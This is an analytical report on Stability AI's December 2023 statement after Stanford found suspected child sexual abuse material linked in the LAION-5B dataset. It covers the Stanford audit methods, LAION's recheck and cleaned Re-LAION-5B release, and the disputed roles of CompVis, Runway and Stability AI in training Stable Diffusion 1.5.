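# Stability AI's December 2023 Response to CSAM Found in LAION-5B

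## What Stability AI said in December 2023

In December 2023, Stability AI, the London startup that develops the Stable Diffusion image generators, gave reporters a short statement responding to a Stanford University report on LAION-5B, a dataset used to train those generators. The report had identified links in the dataset to child sexual abuse material (CSAM), meaning images or video of the sexual abuse of children. Possessing such material is a crime in most countries. A Stability AI spokesperson said that a different company, Runway, had released the model that drew most of the criticism, and that Stability AI used filters on its own models and platform.

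### The dataset, the models and the organisations

LAION-5B is a list of about 5.85 billion web addresses of images, each with a caption. The German nonprofit LAION (Large-scale Artificial Intelligence Open Network) published it in 2022, drawing on Common Crawl, a repository of data from the open internet. The list doesn't contain the images themselves, so anyone who wants to train a model on it must first download them, and ends up with copies of whatever the links led to. LAION's founder, the teacher and researcher Christoph Schuhmann, wanted such a resource to be public so that a handful of powerful companies would not control AI development, according to the Associated Press report *Top AI image generators are getting trained on thousands of illegal pictures* (O'Brien and Hadero, 2023). Stability AI, which used the list, also funded its development, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset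 Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023).

A text-to-image model turns a written description, called a prompt, into a new picture. In July 2023, Stability AI's head of public policy, Ben Brooks, explained to a US Senate subcommittee how such a model is trained (*Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property*, 2023). The software goes through billions of captioned images and links recurring shapes, textures and patterns to words, so that "dog" becomes associated with a certain look of fur. Training produces billions of numerical settings, called parameters. Stability AI's *Implications of AI for the Creative Process* (2023), which the company gave to Congress two months earlier, stressed that the original works "are not stored in the AI model". Even on that account, the training pictures shape what the model can draw, so their content matters.

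Stable Diffusion is an open-weight model, which means its developers publish the parameters and anyone can download them, run the model on a home computer and modify it. Brooks told the senators that the developer may have no relationship with the people who do this. A company can also host a model by running it on its own servers and letting customers reach it through a website or an API (application programming interface, which lets other software send requests). Stability AI did both, and much of its December statement concerns only the hosted service.

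Runway, also known as RunwayML, is a New York company that worked with Stability AI on the early models. In October 2022 it released Stable Diffusion 1.5, the version at the centre of the dispute. Brooks said Stability AI took over "exclusive development" of Stable Diffusion that year. The paper for Congress described the original 2022 release as a collaboration with "research partners".

The Stanford Internet Observatory was a research group that studied abuse on online services. On 20 December 2023 its chief technologist, David Thiel, reported 3,226 suspected instances of CSAM in LAION-5B. Outside organisations had confirmed 1,008 of them. Thiel relied mainly on hash matching, which compares an image's digital fingerprint with those of images that a child protection organisation has already identified as CSAM. This meant that nobody at Stanford had to view the images.

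### The statement, claim by claim

404 Media, a technology news site, printed the longest version of Stability AI's reply, which was eleven sentences long. The spokesperson began by saying that Runway, not Stability AI, had released Stable Diffusion 1.5, but did not address who designed the model, who paid for its training or who chose the training images.

The spokesperson said that Stanford's report "focuses on the LAION-5b dataset as a whole", whereas Stability AI's models were trained on a "filtered subset" of it. The company seems to have wanted readers to infer that bad links in the full dataset do not show that Stability AI trained on the linked images, though it never said so outright.

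Stanford's report is more consistent with this defence than its press announcement is. The abstract of *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) refers to LAION-5B as a dataset "parts of which" went into the Stable Diffusion series, which is close to what the company said. The Stanford Internet Observatory's announcement, *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, says more bluntly that the models "are trained directly on CSAM" in the dataset.

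Brooks had already used the phrase "filtered subset" in July, giving its size as two billion image-caption pairs, or roughly a third of LAION-5B. The May paper had referred only to "a subset". "Filtered" does not necessarily mean filtered for safety, because developers can also filter images by caption language, image size or how attractive they look.

The spokesperson also said that Stability AI had fine-tuned its models after training "to mitigate residual behaviors". Fine-tuning is a further, smaller round of training to change how a finished model responds. The company did not name the behaviors, but in context they are presumably leftover tendencies to produce unwanted images. If so, the company was in effect admitting that the data filter had not removed everything of concern, though not that it had missed CSAM in particular.

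Stability AI also said it prohibited unlawful use of its models and services, including attempts to "edit or create CSAM". For a downloaded model, this prohibition is a condition of the licence. Brooks had told the Senate that Stable Diffusion's licence, the Open Responsible AI License, prohibited a range of unlawful and unethical uses.

The rest of the statement covers technical measures, mostly on Stability AI's hosted service. The company said that it hosted only versions of Stable Diffusion with filters, that it had filters to catch "unsafe prompts or unsafe outputs" on its platform, and that it had invested in labels to help people recognise images made there. Brooks's testimony adds that images from the company's API could carry metadata and invisible watermarks marking them as AI-generated. A later Stability AI transparency report, covering April 2024 to April 2025, confirms that this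 metadata labelling was available only for the API and that the company had not built it into its openly released models.

### What Brooks told Forbes, and what other outlets got

Brooks emailed Forbes comments that overlap heavily with the text in 404 Media, including the commitment to prevent misuse, Runway's release of version 1.5, the filters on prompts and outputs, and the labels. Forbes' *Stable Diffusion 1.5 Was Trained On Illegal Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2023) noted that Stability AI did not appear to have sent any reports of suspected CSAM to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US organisation that collects them. In the one remark that 404 Media did not carry, Brooks answered that "we are not aware of any confirmed cases of CSAM on our platform", and that the company was committed to reporting to the center "as appropriate".

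Brooks's assurance applied only to "confirmed" cases on "our platform", the hosted service where customers type prompts and upload pictures. It did not cover the training data or what people did with downloaded copies. It also left out any cases that nobody had looked for, since those could not have been confirmed.

Stability AI told O'Brien and Hadero of the Associated Press that "since taking over the exclusive development of Stable Diffusion", it had taken "proactive steps to mitigate the risk of misuse". This passage is missing from 404 Media's text. Its opening clause dates the company's responsibility from the takeover and excludes earlier models. 404 Media's version refers to "Stability AI models" without that limit.

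The Register, a British technology site, asked Stability AI whether it had known about the CSAM in LAION-5B and whether any had got into its models. The spokesperson declined to answer the first question and responded to the second by again citing the "filtered subset". The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023) pointed out that this left open whether the subset had contained CSAM. It also reported, unlike the other outlets, that Stability AI had disagreed with Runway's decision to release version 1.5.

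Other outlets summarized part of the statement Stability AI gave Bloomberg. According to Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023), a spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had filtered the LAION data before training on it, then gave the sentence about unsafe prompts and outputs in the same words as in 404 Media. According to SiliconANGLE's *Researchers find child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B AI training dataset* (2023), the company told Bloomberg that Stable Diffusion 2.0 had used a subset with less unsafe content. If SiliconANGLE reported this correctly, it is the only place where Stability AI tied the "filtered subset" to a numbered version. However, the report is second-hand, and the longer text in 404 Media contains no similar claim.

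### When the comments arrived

According to Gizmodo's *An Influential AI Dataset Contains Thousands of Suspected Child Sexual Abuse Images*, LAION received an embargoed copy of the report a day before its release and took its datasets offline on Tuesday 19 December. Stability AI commented on Wednesday, after the report was out. Bloomberg Law's *Large AI Dataset Has Over 1,000 Child Abuse Images, Report Says* (2023) is timestamped noon UTC, or 7 a.m. in New York. Fortune's copy of the Associated Press story, timestamped 8:05 a.m., includes the company's reply, which suggests that Stability AI responded quickly, unless an editor added the reply later without changing the timestamp.

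Several outlets published their stories without Stability AI's statement. Gizmodo had asked for comment and promised an update. The Register first reported that the company had not responded, then added its answers at the end of the article. 404 Media, which had seen the report before publication, added the statement to its story, saying the spokesperson gave it "following publication of the paper".

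Forbes went further and updated both its story and the headline to reflect the company's comments, according to a note at the end of the article. An aggregator's copy has what appears to be the first headline, *Stable Diffusion Was Trained On Illegal Child Sexual Abuse Material*. The revised headline includes the version number "1.5". The point about Runway thus immediately changed how one large outlet framed the story, although the revised article's first sentence still attributes the problem to Stable Diffusion in general and describes it as Stability AI's product.

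Stability AI appears never to have posted the statement. The AI Incident Database's *Child Sexual Abuse Material Taints Image Generators*, a public collection of 18 reports on the affair, includes the response LAION posted on its website but none from Stability AI. Stability AI's safety page, *Stable Safety*, makes general commitments in similar language but does not include the December statement. Readers therefore depend on what journalists chose to quote and cannot check small differences in wording between outlets against an original.

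### Three places to filter

Developers can filter at three points. A training-data filter removes images before the model learns from them, which affects what every downloaded copy of the model can generate. A prompt filter checks a user's request and refuses it if it breaks the rules, before the model generates an image. An output filter checks the finished image and withholds it if it breaks the rules. Prompt and output filters that a company runs on its own servers are hosted-service filters, and they don't affect copies of the model on other people's computers. The US standards agency NIST also covers training data, inputs and outputs separately in its guidance on AI-generated CSAM (CSAM produced or altered with a generative model).

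Stability AI knew the distinction. In July, Brooks had told the Senate that the company applied filters to training data "in versions of Stable Diffusion developed exclusively by Stability AI" and, in a separate sentence, that its applications and APIs blocked unsafe prompts and images. The safety page lists the two measures in separate bullet points.

The filters described in the December statement could be filters on training data or checks on customers' requests. The spokesperson said that Stability AI "only hosts versions of Stable Diffusion that include filters on its API", and added that "these filters" keep unsafe content "from reaching the models". Most readers will attach "on its API" to "filters" and conclude that the passage is about checks on customers' requests. But the phrase can also go with "hosts", which would mean that the company offers, through its API, only versions of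 the model whose training data it had filtered.

The second reading is probably the intended one. O'Brien and Hadero took it that way, writing that the company "only hosts filtered versions". The statement continues, "by removing that content before it ever reaches the model". Brooks's July testimony uses the same clause with "data" instead of "content", and there it plainly refers to training images. In the statement's next sentence, the company introduces its prompt and output filters with "Additionally", which would be odd if it had just described them.

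The passage is ambiguous, but under either reading the protection does not extend to Stable Diffusion 1.5 on a private computer. If the passage is about requests, the protection applies only on Stability AI's servers. If it is about training data, the protection is inside the model, but the passage covers only the versions the company had chosen to host.

### What the company left out

In the statement, Stability AI did not specify what the filter behind the "filtered subset" looked for, how strict it was, or whether Stability AI or LAION had applied it. The only version number the company gave was 1.5, which it attributed to Runway. By the end of 2023, several versions of Stable Diffusion had been released under different arrangements between the partners, so a claim about one version may not be true of another.

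The company also did not say whether anybody had compared its training images with lists of known CSAM. Filtering for explicit content is a separate check and is not evidence that this was done. A filter estimates how explicit an image looks, so it can miss an illegal image that scores as harmless. Comparison with known CSAM, called hash matching, detects images that specialists have already identified, whatever their score, but it cannot detect new ones.

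Stability AI's transparency report for 2024–25 gave the kind of detail missing from its December 2023 response. It lists the two methods separately: classifiers for explicit content, and hash lists from the child safety organisations Thorn and the Internet Watch Foundation. Stability AI reported that it had checked "a subset of our current training data" against the hash lists and detected no CSAM. It is unclear from this wording whether that subset included any of the images used to train the 2022 models.

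## How many illegal links the dataset held: the Stanford audit and LAION's recheck

The December statement distinguished LAION-5B as a whole from the part that Stability AI used. How much that distinction matters depends partly on how much CSAM the whole dataset contained. Thiel counted 3,226 suspected entries in 2023. LAION checked the dataset by a different method and counted 2,236 in 2024. Neither figure is a full count, and both are tiny compared with the dataset's 5.85 billion entries.

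### How Thiel searched

Thiel started the audit in September 2023 after a tip from Alex Champandard, an AI researcher who had found a suspicious entry, according to 404 Media. Champandard had also noticed that someone had flagged an entry in August 2022 to Hugging Face, a site that hosted the dataset. Seven months later, an engineer who had worked on LAION-5B replied that the link was dead and that the team had removed it anyway. Thiel said in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (Hendrix, 2023) that such reports had circulated for some time, but nobody had measured the problem, partly because the law bars most people from searching for CSAM, even to prove that it is there.

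Thiel checked links with PhotoDNA, a Microsoft hash-matching service that fetches each image from its link. He recalled that it accepted about five requests a second by default. At that rate, checking all 5.85 billion links would have taken 37 years, so he began with those that LAION's own classifier had marked as probably unsafe. The classifier gives each image a score from 0 to 1, called p_unsafe, for how likely it is to be sexually explicit or otherwise unsafe.

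Stanford sent the matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P), a charity whose staff can legally view such images. C3P removed false matches and noted cases where it could not judge a person's age. Thiel then looked for other entries in the dataset that resembled the confirmed ones and ran those through PhotoDNA too.

MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse* gives the numbers for one portion of the dataset. The first round produced 27 matches. A search for similar entries then produced 2,773 candidates, of which 1,954 were still online, and PhotoDNA matched 88 of those. This raised the total from 27 to 115, so the classifier's scores alone would have been a poor guide. The 88 matches came from 43 different images, some of which appeared up to eight times.

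Two more checks covered what PhotoDNA could miss. Software from Thorn estimated whether unmatched images might be new CSAM, and C3P reviewed the highest-scoring ones. Thiel also compared fingerprints stored in the dataset with a list from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. These were exact fingerprints, which change completely if the file changes at all, so they miss edited copies. PhotoDNA's perceptual fingerprints can still match after small changes, but exact fingerprints stored in the dataset can be checked even when the images have since gone offline.

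### The suspected, the validated and the stray totals

The 3,226 suspected instances amount to about one entry in 1.8 million. The Blaze's *Child sexual abuse material found in AI training dataset* quotes Thiel calling them "dataset entries", which means an image listed several times counts several times.

The 2,218 entries that were not among the 1,008 validated ones may also have linked to CSAM, because C3P could not have inspected pictures that had disappeared from the web. The Stanford Internet Observatory said that C3P had confirmed matches "where possible", and LAION later described the 1,008 as links that were still live when Thiel checked them.

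Several outlets gave other totals. Techyes (2023), in a copy of The Verge's story, gave "at least 1,679", and heise online's *RE-LAION-5B* gave 1,673. The 404 Media article that reported 3,226 also referred to at least 2,000 entries. The origin of these figures is unclear. They may come from different versions of Thiel's report, since Stanford's catalogue record lists seven modifications after publication, six of them within a week, or they may count the results of only some of the search methods. The figure of 3,226 is better supported because it appears in the report itself, and LAION adopted the figure of 1,008 in its review.

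### Why Thiel called it an undercount

Thiel called his result a "significant undercount" in a passage that IT World Canada reproduced. The lists of known CSAM are incomplete, and the classifier that guided the search is inaccurate. Many images had gone offline, and Stanford had no access to the copies LAION had worked from.

Thiel could roughly estimate only one of these gaps. About 30% of the links he checked were dead, which matches the MediaPost example. If dead links had led to CSAM as often as live ones, the true total would be about 43% higher than the count. Thiel told Hendrix that 30 to 50% was plausible, and that he expected CSAM to disappear from the web faster than other images. His "gut feeling" was that the real number could be two to five times what he had found. That would mean roughly 6,500 to 16,000 entries, based on the 3,226 suspected ones. He gave no calculation for this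 wider range, and added that the total was not "massively bigger" than what he had detected.

Dead links still matter for judging the models, because a company that downloaded the images in 2022 would have received pictures that were gone by the time Stanford looked. Thiel told 404 Media that anyone who had downloaded the full dataset "absolutely" had CSAM unless they had taken extraordinary steps to prevent it. Stability AI said it had used only a subset.

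Thiel was more cautious about how the images affected the models. He wrote that their presence did not necessarily change output drastically, because a model can already combine what it has learned about children with what it has learned about sexual activity. He thought the images "likely" still had some influence. Repeated copies particularly worried him, since a model trained on the same picture many times is more likely to produce something resembling it, and these pictures show real victims.

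The audit did not test these judgements experimentally. Thiel told Hendrix that researchers still needed to study how the material had affected the training of Stable Diffusion 1.5. His evidence that the dataset contained CSAM is therefore much stronger than his evidence that CSAM gave the models abilities they would otherwise have lacked.

### LAION's takedown and the dispute over notice

LAION withdrew its datasets on 19 December 2023, the day before Stanford published. In its notice *Safety Review for LAION 5B*, LAION (2023) called the withdrawal temporary and said it had a "zero tolerance policy for illegal content". It pointed to the "rigorous filters" it had applied before release, and said it was already working with the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds CSAM online and gets it removed. After speaking with Hamburg's data protection commissioner, LAION added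 that European privacy law required CSAM data to be deleted immediately.

Thiel criticised LAION's filters, telling Hendrix that it had relied on its own keywords and image classifier when a child safety organisation could have helped it remove all known CSAM while it was assembling the list. LAION's lead engineer, Richard Vencu, had acknowledged the risk in a public chat in 2021, writing that the team had tried to eliminate links to such material but that "there's no guarantee all of them are out", according to 404 Media.

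Eight months later, in *Releasing Re-LAION-5B*, LAION (2024) complained that it had learned of the audit from Bloomberg only a day before publication, although Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months. Gizmodo reported that LAION had received an embargoed copy, which is compatible with LAION's account if the copy came from a journalist. Computer security researchers usually warn the owner of a flawed product privately and allow time for a fix before they publish. LAION argued that Stanford should have done the same, and that its failure to do so had left the links available for longer.

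Thiel confirmed to 404 Media that he had not communicated with LAION before the release, and said his team did not mean the report as "some kind of gotcha" for anyone. That answers a charge of bad faith, but LAION objected to the timing, and it has a reasonable case. It took the dataset down within about a day of hearing the news, so it could presumably have done so weeks earlier if told sooner. The benefit would have been limited, however, because earlier notice would not have recalled the copies others had already downloaded, and Stanford did report the links to the two child protection organisations best placed to have the images themselves removed.

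### The recheck

Between February and April 2024, LAION compared its dataset with lists of fingerprints from C3P, the IWF and Thiel. It did not have to open any links, because it had computed exact fingerprints for the images in early 2023 to detect whether anyone had swapped the picture behind a link.

| Source of the list | Fingerprints supplied | Matches in LAION-5B |
|---|---|---|
| C3P | 14 million | 1,129 |
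| IWF | 2.2 million | 18 |
| Thiel | 3,114 | 1,714 |
| Sum of the rows | about 16.2 million | 2,861 |
| Total reported by LAION | | 2,236 |

LAION wrote the three match counts as a sum equal to 2,236, but they add up to 2,861. The difference of 625 presumably comes from links that matched more than one list. Such overlap is to be expected, since C3P had validated many of Thiel's finds.

If that is right, 522 of the 2,236 links matched a C3P or IWF fingerprint but none of Thiel's, which fits his view that he had not found everything. It is harder to explain why at least 1,400 of the 3,114 fingerprints Thiel supplied matched nothing, since they presumably came from images he had found through LAION-5B. Websites may have re-saved some of the pictures, for example at a smaller size, which would make exact matching fail. LAION's fingerprints dated from early 2023 and Thiel's audit from that autumn,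 so files had time to change. LAION did not discuss the discrepancy.

LAION called 2,236 a "strict upper bound" on the links to potential CSAM known to its partners, and said the number "clearly refutes" claims that the dataset had contained many thousands of them. The first statement is roughly right if "known" means that an exact copy of the file was on one of the lists. The second is too strong, because Thiel's higher estimates include images that no organisation had yet identified and copies that exact matching would miss. A search limited to listed files cannot rule those out, so LAION's figure does not contradict Thiel's higher estimates.

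LAION also reasoned that about 1,228 of its matches were probably dead links, since Stanford had confirmed only 1,008 as live. This matters for how much CSAM a person could have reached through the list in 2024, but much less for how much was available for training. All but one of the matches were based on the image rather than the web address, so LAION must have had access to those images when it computed the fingerprints. They were probably also available to anyone who downloaded the dataset to train a model in 2022.

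### Re-LAION-5B

On 30 August 2024 LAION released Re-LAION-5B, a cleaned version without the 2,236 links, in two editions. The "research" edition also leaves out entries with a p_unsafe score above 0.95 if keyword filters, built on advice from child protection organisations, flag the text as suspicious. The "research-safe" edition leaves out everything above 0.45, which removes most sexually explicit images. A cutoff of 0.95 alone would not have been enough, because Thiel had given LAION fingerprints for 92 samples that scored below it.

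Anyone who wants either edition must apply through Hugging Face, state an affiliation and agree to use the data for research. LAION strongly advises against using the datasets in industry or building end products with them in their original form. It said this advice had not changed since the original release.

The wider removals also solved a problem that had troubled Thiel. He had first hoped to delete the bad links and publish a corrected list, but many people still had the old list, and comparing the two would have given them a directory of CSAM. LAION removed tens of millions of other links at the same time, most of them neutral by its account, so that a comparison does not single out the illegal ones. People with older copies can still clean them by deleting every link missing from the new version.

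LAION's published totals don't quite add up. Re-LAION-5B has 5,526,641,167 entries, about 320 million fewer than the original 5.85 billion. LAION said it removed 65 million entries from the research edition and 176 million from the safer one, but did not specify which edition the total describes. Even if it describes the safer edition, nearly 150 million entries are unaccounted for. The gap may exist partly because the removal figures are estimates. LAION's percentages correspond exactly to a round two billion entries, which suggests that it measured the English part and scaled up. It may also have dropped entries for which it had no fingerprint because the image was already offline in early 2023. LAION confirmed neither explanation, but nothing suggests that the missing entries are further CSAM.

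LAION also removed another group of links for privacy reasons. Human Rights Watch (2024) had found personal photos of 362 Australian and 358 Brazilian children in the dataset, and warned that training on pictures of real children helps models create convincing fakes of any child. LAION counted 399 reported links, none of which led to illegal material. It could confirm private information in only some of them but removed every match. LAION's count is lower at least partly because it counted links rather than children.

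### What a cleaned list cannot change

Researchers have since adopted Re-LAION-5B, the safer version of the dataset. *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) took its sample of natural images from it because the team could no longer get the original. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) used it to build a set of 19 million images with new captions.

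The reuse with the strictest filtering is *MONET* (2026), an image dataset that combines several sources. It kept English LAION entries only if they also appeared in the safer edition of Re-LAION-5B, a filter that removed 1.29 million images. Three classifiers for explicit content then removed another 1.19 million from the combined collection. Those later removals are not evidence of CSAM in Re-LAION-5B, since the classifiers looked for explicit content in general and the collection included other data. No outside group appears to have repeated Thiel's audit on the cleaned version, so the claim that it is free of known CSAM rests on LAION's own matching against lists from July 2024.

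Related datasets may have the same problem. Thiel scanned only LAION's datasets, according to Fortune (2023). CommonPool, intended as a follow-up to LAION-5B, overlaps with it substantially because both draw on Common Crawl, according to *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025). In 2025 the Canadian Centre for Child Protection reported known CSAM in another dataset used in AI research. Amazon checked its own AI training data against fingerprints of known CSAM and filed hundreds of thousands of reports as a result, according to Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. The number of reports is not comparable with the number of links in LAION's dataset, but Amazon's scan shows that a large company can run this check on its training data.

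Thiel doubted that cleaning the datasets was enough. In December 2023 he told 404 Media that the LAION datasets "kind of just need to be scratched" and that sites should stop hosting them, though he allowed that researchers might keep and clean copies. Speaking to Hendrix nine days after publication, he was somewhat more open to future use of the data if someone rebuilt it substantially, for example by removing explicit images or images of children. When Re-LAION-5B appeared, he commended LAION for significant improvements, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*.

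Deleting a link from the dataset does not change a model already trained on the image. Outsiders also cannot easily tell which newer models are affected, which *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) attributes to developers' growing reluctance to disclose their training data. Thiel told Hendrix that limiting access to the datasets made some sense, but that "the majority of the harm is really in the models". At the end of 2023, he knew of no one who had withdrawn a model in response to his findings.

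## Who made Stable Diffusion 1.5 and what its training data was filtered for

If most of the harm is in the models, as Thiel said, then it matters who made them and which images they were trained on. Runway released version 1.5, as Stability AI said, but the model came out of a joint project that ran on computers Stability AI provided, and the company was also involved in the earlier 1.x versions. The company's claim about a "filtered subset" is weaker. Version 2.0 had a filter for explicit images, but the developers' documentation lists none for any 1.x version.

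### The Munich group and Stability AI's computers

The most detailed account of the early models comes from the High Court of Justice's judgment in *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), a copyright and trade mark case brought in London by the photo agency Getty Images. The judge, Joanna Smith, went through the emails, chat logs and release pages from 2022.

Stable Diffusion's design came from CompVis, a computer vision research group at Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich. In December 2021, Robin Rombach of CompVis, Patrick Esser of Runway and others published a method called latent diffusion. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture matching the prompt remains. The latent version works on compressed images, which takes much less computing power. CompVis trained its first such model on an older LAION list of about 400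 million images, without Stability AI's involvement.

Stability AI became involved the following year, when its founder, Emad Mostaque, agreed to give Rombach and a colleague access to a large cluster of Amazon servers. CompVis used the servers to train versions 1.1 to 1.4 and published all four on its own pages around 22 August 2022. The licence named Rombach, Esser and "contributors" as the copyright owners, and CompVis thanked Stability AI for a "generous compute donation".

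The company contributed more than the donation. Its staff were discussing the training with Rombach and Esser by June 2022, and that month Mostaque wrote to Amazon about a model "we are training". Smith read this as the way collaborators talk. She thought a later staff chat suggested that Stability AI had done more than pay for the servers, but that it did not establish how much more. In its August announcement, the company said that Esser and Rombach had led the work, with support from several groups including its "own generative AI team".

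Smith held that Stability AI was not directly liable for what CompVis published on its own pages. The ruling supports the company's account of who released versions 1.1 to 1.4, but it doesn't mean the company's role in making them was small. Stability AI would not have been directly liable even if it had directed or commissioned the work, and Getty had dropped any argument that the partners were jointly liable.

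Stability AI also offered the 1.x models itself, through an API and, for version 1.4, through its website DreamStudio. By mid-October 2022, Mostaque was telling reporters that DreamStudio's users had made over 170 million images. CompVis had advised against using the models in products without additional safety mechanisms, which Stability AI may well have added.

Stability AI's support for LAION-5B included server access. It admitted in the Getty case that it donated this access at about the time the dataset came out, in March 2022. Thorn's *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials* names Hugging Face as the other funder. EVOX Productions, a car photography company now suing over copyright, alleges in its *Complaint for Copyright Infringement* (2026) that a substantial reason for the funding was to get enough images to train Stable Diffusion. No court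 has ruled on that allegation, though the order of events is consistent with it.

Stability AI declined to tell The Register whether it had known about CSAM in the dataset. According to the judgment, a Mr Vencu had worked for the company since February 2022, providing computing and storage to its research teams. He is apparently the LAION engineer who wrote in 2021 that some illegal links might have slipped through. His warning was about an earlier stage of LAION's work, and there is no evidence that he repeated it to Stability AI's managers. Still, someone on the staff seems to have had reason to suspect a problem before anyone trained a Stable Diffusion model on LAION-5B.

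### Runway's release and the takedown request

Runway uploaded version 1.5 to Hugging Face in October 2022, and Stability AI immediately objected. In *Legal issue(s)*, a public discussion thread attached to the model, Hugging Face employee julien-c reported that Stability AI had requested the model's removal as "a leak of their IP". Hugging Face was still waiting for a formal legal request and did not know what the two companies had agreed. It marked the model as disputed and asked both companies to explain themselves publicly.

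Runway's chief executive replied in the thread that there had been no breach. He wrote that the new version continued the research of Esser and Rombach, who had developed Stable Diffusion, and that the model was under an open licence. He also thanked Stability AI for "the compute donation to retrain the original model". Stability AI's lawyers then withdrew the request, and Hugging Face closed the thread.

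Daniel Jeffries, then Stability AI's chief information officer, defended the company's slower approach in a blog post, *Why we chose not to release Stable Diffusion 1.5 as quickly*, which is no longer online. The title shows that the company regarded the delay as its own decision, but its reasons are less clear. Anonymous commenters in the Hugging Face thread attributed the delay to fears about fake sexual images of celebrities and to pressure from a member of the US Congress, but they had no verifiable inside knowledge. The only reason Hugging Face reported for the takedown was intellectual property.

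This episode is the best evidence for Stability AI's first claim. The company objected to the release 14 months before Stanford's report, so it did not invent the disagreement in response to the report. Publishing an open-weight model is also a separate and more consequential decision than training one, because nobody can recall the copies afterwards. Stability AI did not make that decision and briefly tried to reverse it, so it would be unfair to treat the company as if it had released the model itself.

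Even so, the takedown request is awkward for Stability AI because the company called version 1.5 its own intellectual property in October 2022, then presented it as another company's release in December 2023. Holding 1.5 back would also have had a limited effect, because version 1.4, trained on the same set of images, had been freely available since August 2022.

### Who trained version 1.5

Runway has since deleted its page for the model, but a user's copy, Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*, preserves the technical details. A model card is a page where developers describe a model's training, uses and limits. This one names Rombach and Esser as the developers, not either company.

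The card also shows that the developers made version 1.5 by training version 1.2 for another 595,000 steps, where a step is one small adjustment of the model after it has processed a batch of images. Version 1.2 had already been trained for 946,000 steps, so about three-fifths of the steps that produced 1.5 came from a model that CompVis had published in August. The early steps used smaller images and took less computation, so this fraction doesn't measure effort. Any CSAM in the early training data could still have influenced 1.5. Version 1.4 was also made from 1.2, with 225,000 further steps.

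Runway's thanks for the donated computing suggest that the last 595,000 training steps also ran on Stability AI's servers. The model card lists 256 Amazon-hosted processors, which fits, but this is weak evidence about version 1.5. The card for version 1.3 lists the same hardware and number of hours, so the developers probably copied those entries forward.

Recent court filings have made it less clear who made the model. Runway, also a defendant in the EVOX case, argued in October 2026 that it had not trained the model, according to PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026). Stability AI argued that the training was fair use and that EVOX had sued too late. In doing so, it did not admit to training the model, since a defendant moving to dismiss can argue that a claim fails even if the alleged facts are true. In another US case, *Andersen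 v. Stability AI Ltd*, a group of artists alleges that Runway helped train Stable Diffusion and then distributed it with Stability AI.

Stability AI says it did not release version 1.5, and Runway says it did not train Stable Diffusion. Both statements could be true, because the model card credits two individuals. Esser worked for Runway. Rombach was at the university when the project began and joined Stability AI as head of research in autumn 2022, around the time 1.5 came out. Runway's denial is still hard to reconcile with its chief executive's 2022 post, unless Runway does not count Esser's work as its own or is referring to an earlier version.

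Short summaries of who made Stable Diffusion 1.5 tend to leave out CompVis, a university research group. IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024), for example, described the model as "created by the AI company Runway with funding from Stability AI". Thorn more accurately said that Runway released the model, building on work with CompVis, and that Stability AI supplied computing power.

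Stability AI could have avoided some of the confusion. Two weeks before the first public release, Apolinário Passos, apparently an engineer at Hugging Face, warned in a group chat that the open model and the company's filtered service would share a name. If someone used the open version to make "horrible things", he wrote, the two would be hard to separate. He suggested calling the academic model something else, but the partners kept the name. That November, *Stable Diffusion’s push to develop A.I. ‘art’ technology is like a sprint* (Meyer, 2022) simply credited Stability AI with introducing the image generator to the world.

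### What the developers filtered out

The "filtered subset" can be checked fairly directly against the model cards. The main entries come from CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-3 Model Card* (which covers versions 1.1 to 1.4), the copy of Runway's card, and Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card*. The High Court of Justice described the later versions.

| Version | Published by | Images used, all from LAION-5B | Filters listed | p_unsafe cutoff |
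|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | CompVis, August 2022 | English-caption list, then a high-resolution set of 170 million | Language, then size (1,024 pixels or more) | None |
| 1.2 and 1.3 | CompVis, August 2022 | "Improved aesthetics" set | Size (512 pixels or more), aesthetic score above 5, watermark probability below 0.5 | None |
| 1.4 | CompVis, August 2022 | "Aesthetics v2 5+" set | Aesthetic score | None |
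| 1.5 | Runway, October 2022 | Same set as 1.4 | Aesthetic score | None |
| 2.0 | Stability AI, November 2022 | New subset | Explicit content, aesthetic score of 4.5 or more, size in later training | 0.1 |
| 2.1 | Stability AI, December 2022 | Further training on top of 2.0 | As 2.0, with a changed setting for explicit content | Changed from 0.1 |
| XL | Stability AI, 2023 | Subset not specified | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

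An aesthetic score is a program's estimate of how attractive people would find an image. For the 1.x models, the developers selected large images with high aesthetic scores that were also, in at least some stages, unlikely to carry a watermark. They listed no filter for sexual content. The model cards warn that LAION-5B "contains adult material" and that the model is not fit for products without further safety measures. LAION had also scored its images for explicitness, so the developers could have filtered on that score too.

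The filters for size and appearance may have removed some illegal images by accident, but they did not apply to the first stage of training version 1.1, which drew on LAION's whole English-language list of about two billion entries. That stage ran for 237,000 steps at 2,048 images per step, or about 485 million images. If the batch size stayed constant and no image was repeated, each image on the list had roughly a one in four chance of being included, whatever it showed. Versions 1.2 to 1.5 all built on version 1.1.

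The size Brooks gave the Senate for the "filtered subset" matches that of the English list. He may have been describing the starting point for a stricter selection, but the English list itself was filtered mainly by caption language.

The 1.x developers did not remove duplicates either, and according to the model cards, the models had partly memorised some repeated images. Such memorisation was one of Thiel's worries about CSAM. The technical experts in the Getty case cited research that found memorisation of images with 200 to 3,000 copies in the training data. In the part of Thiel's results that MediaPost described, the repeated images appeared up to eight times. Training on the same data several times would increase the exposure, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the model is unlikely to closely reproduce a particular illegal image. The gap is much weaker evidence about whether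 such images affected the model in more general ways.

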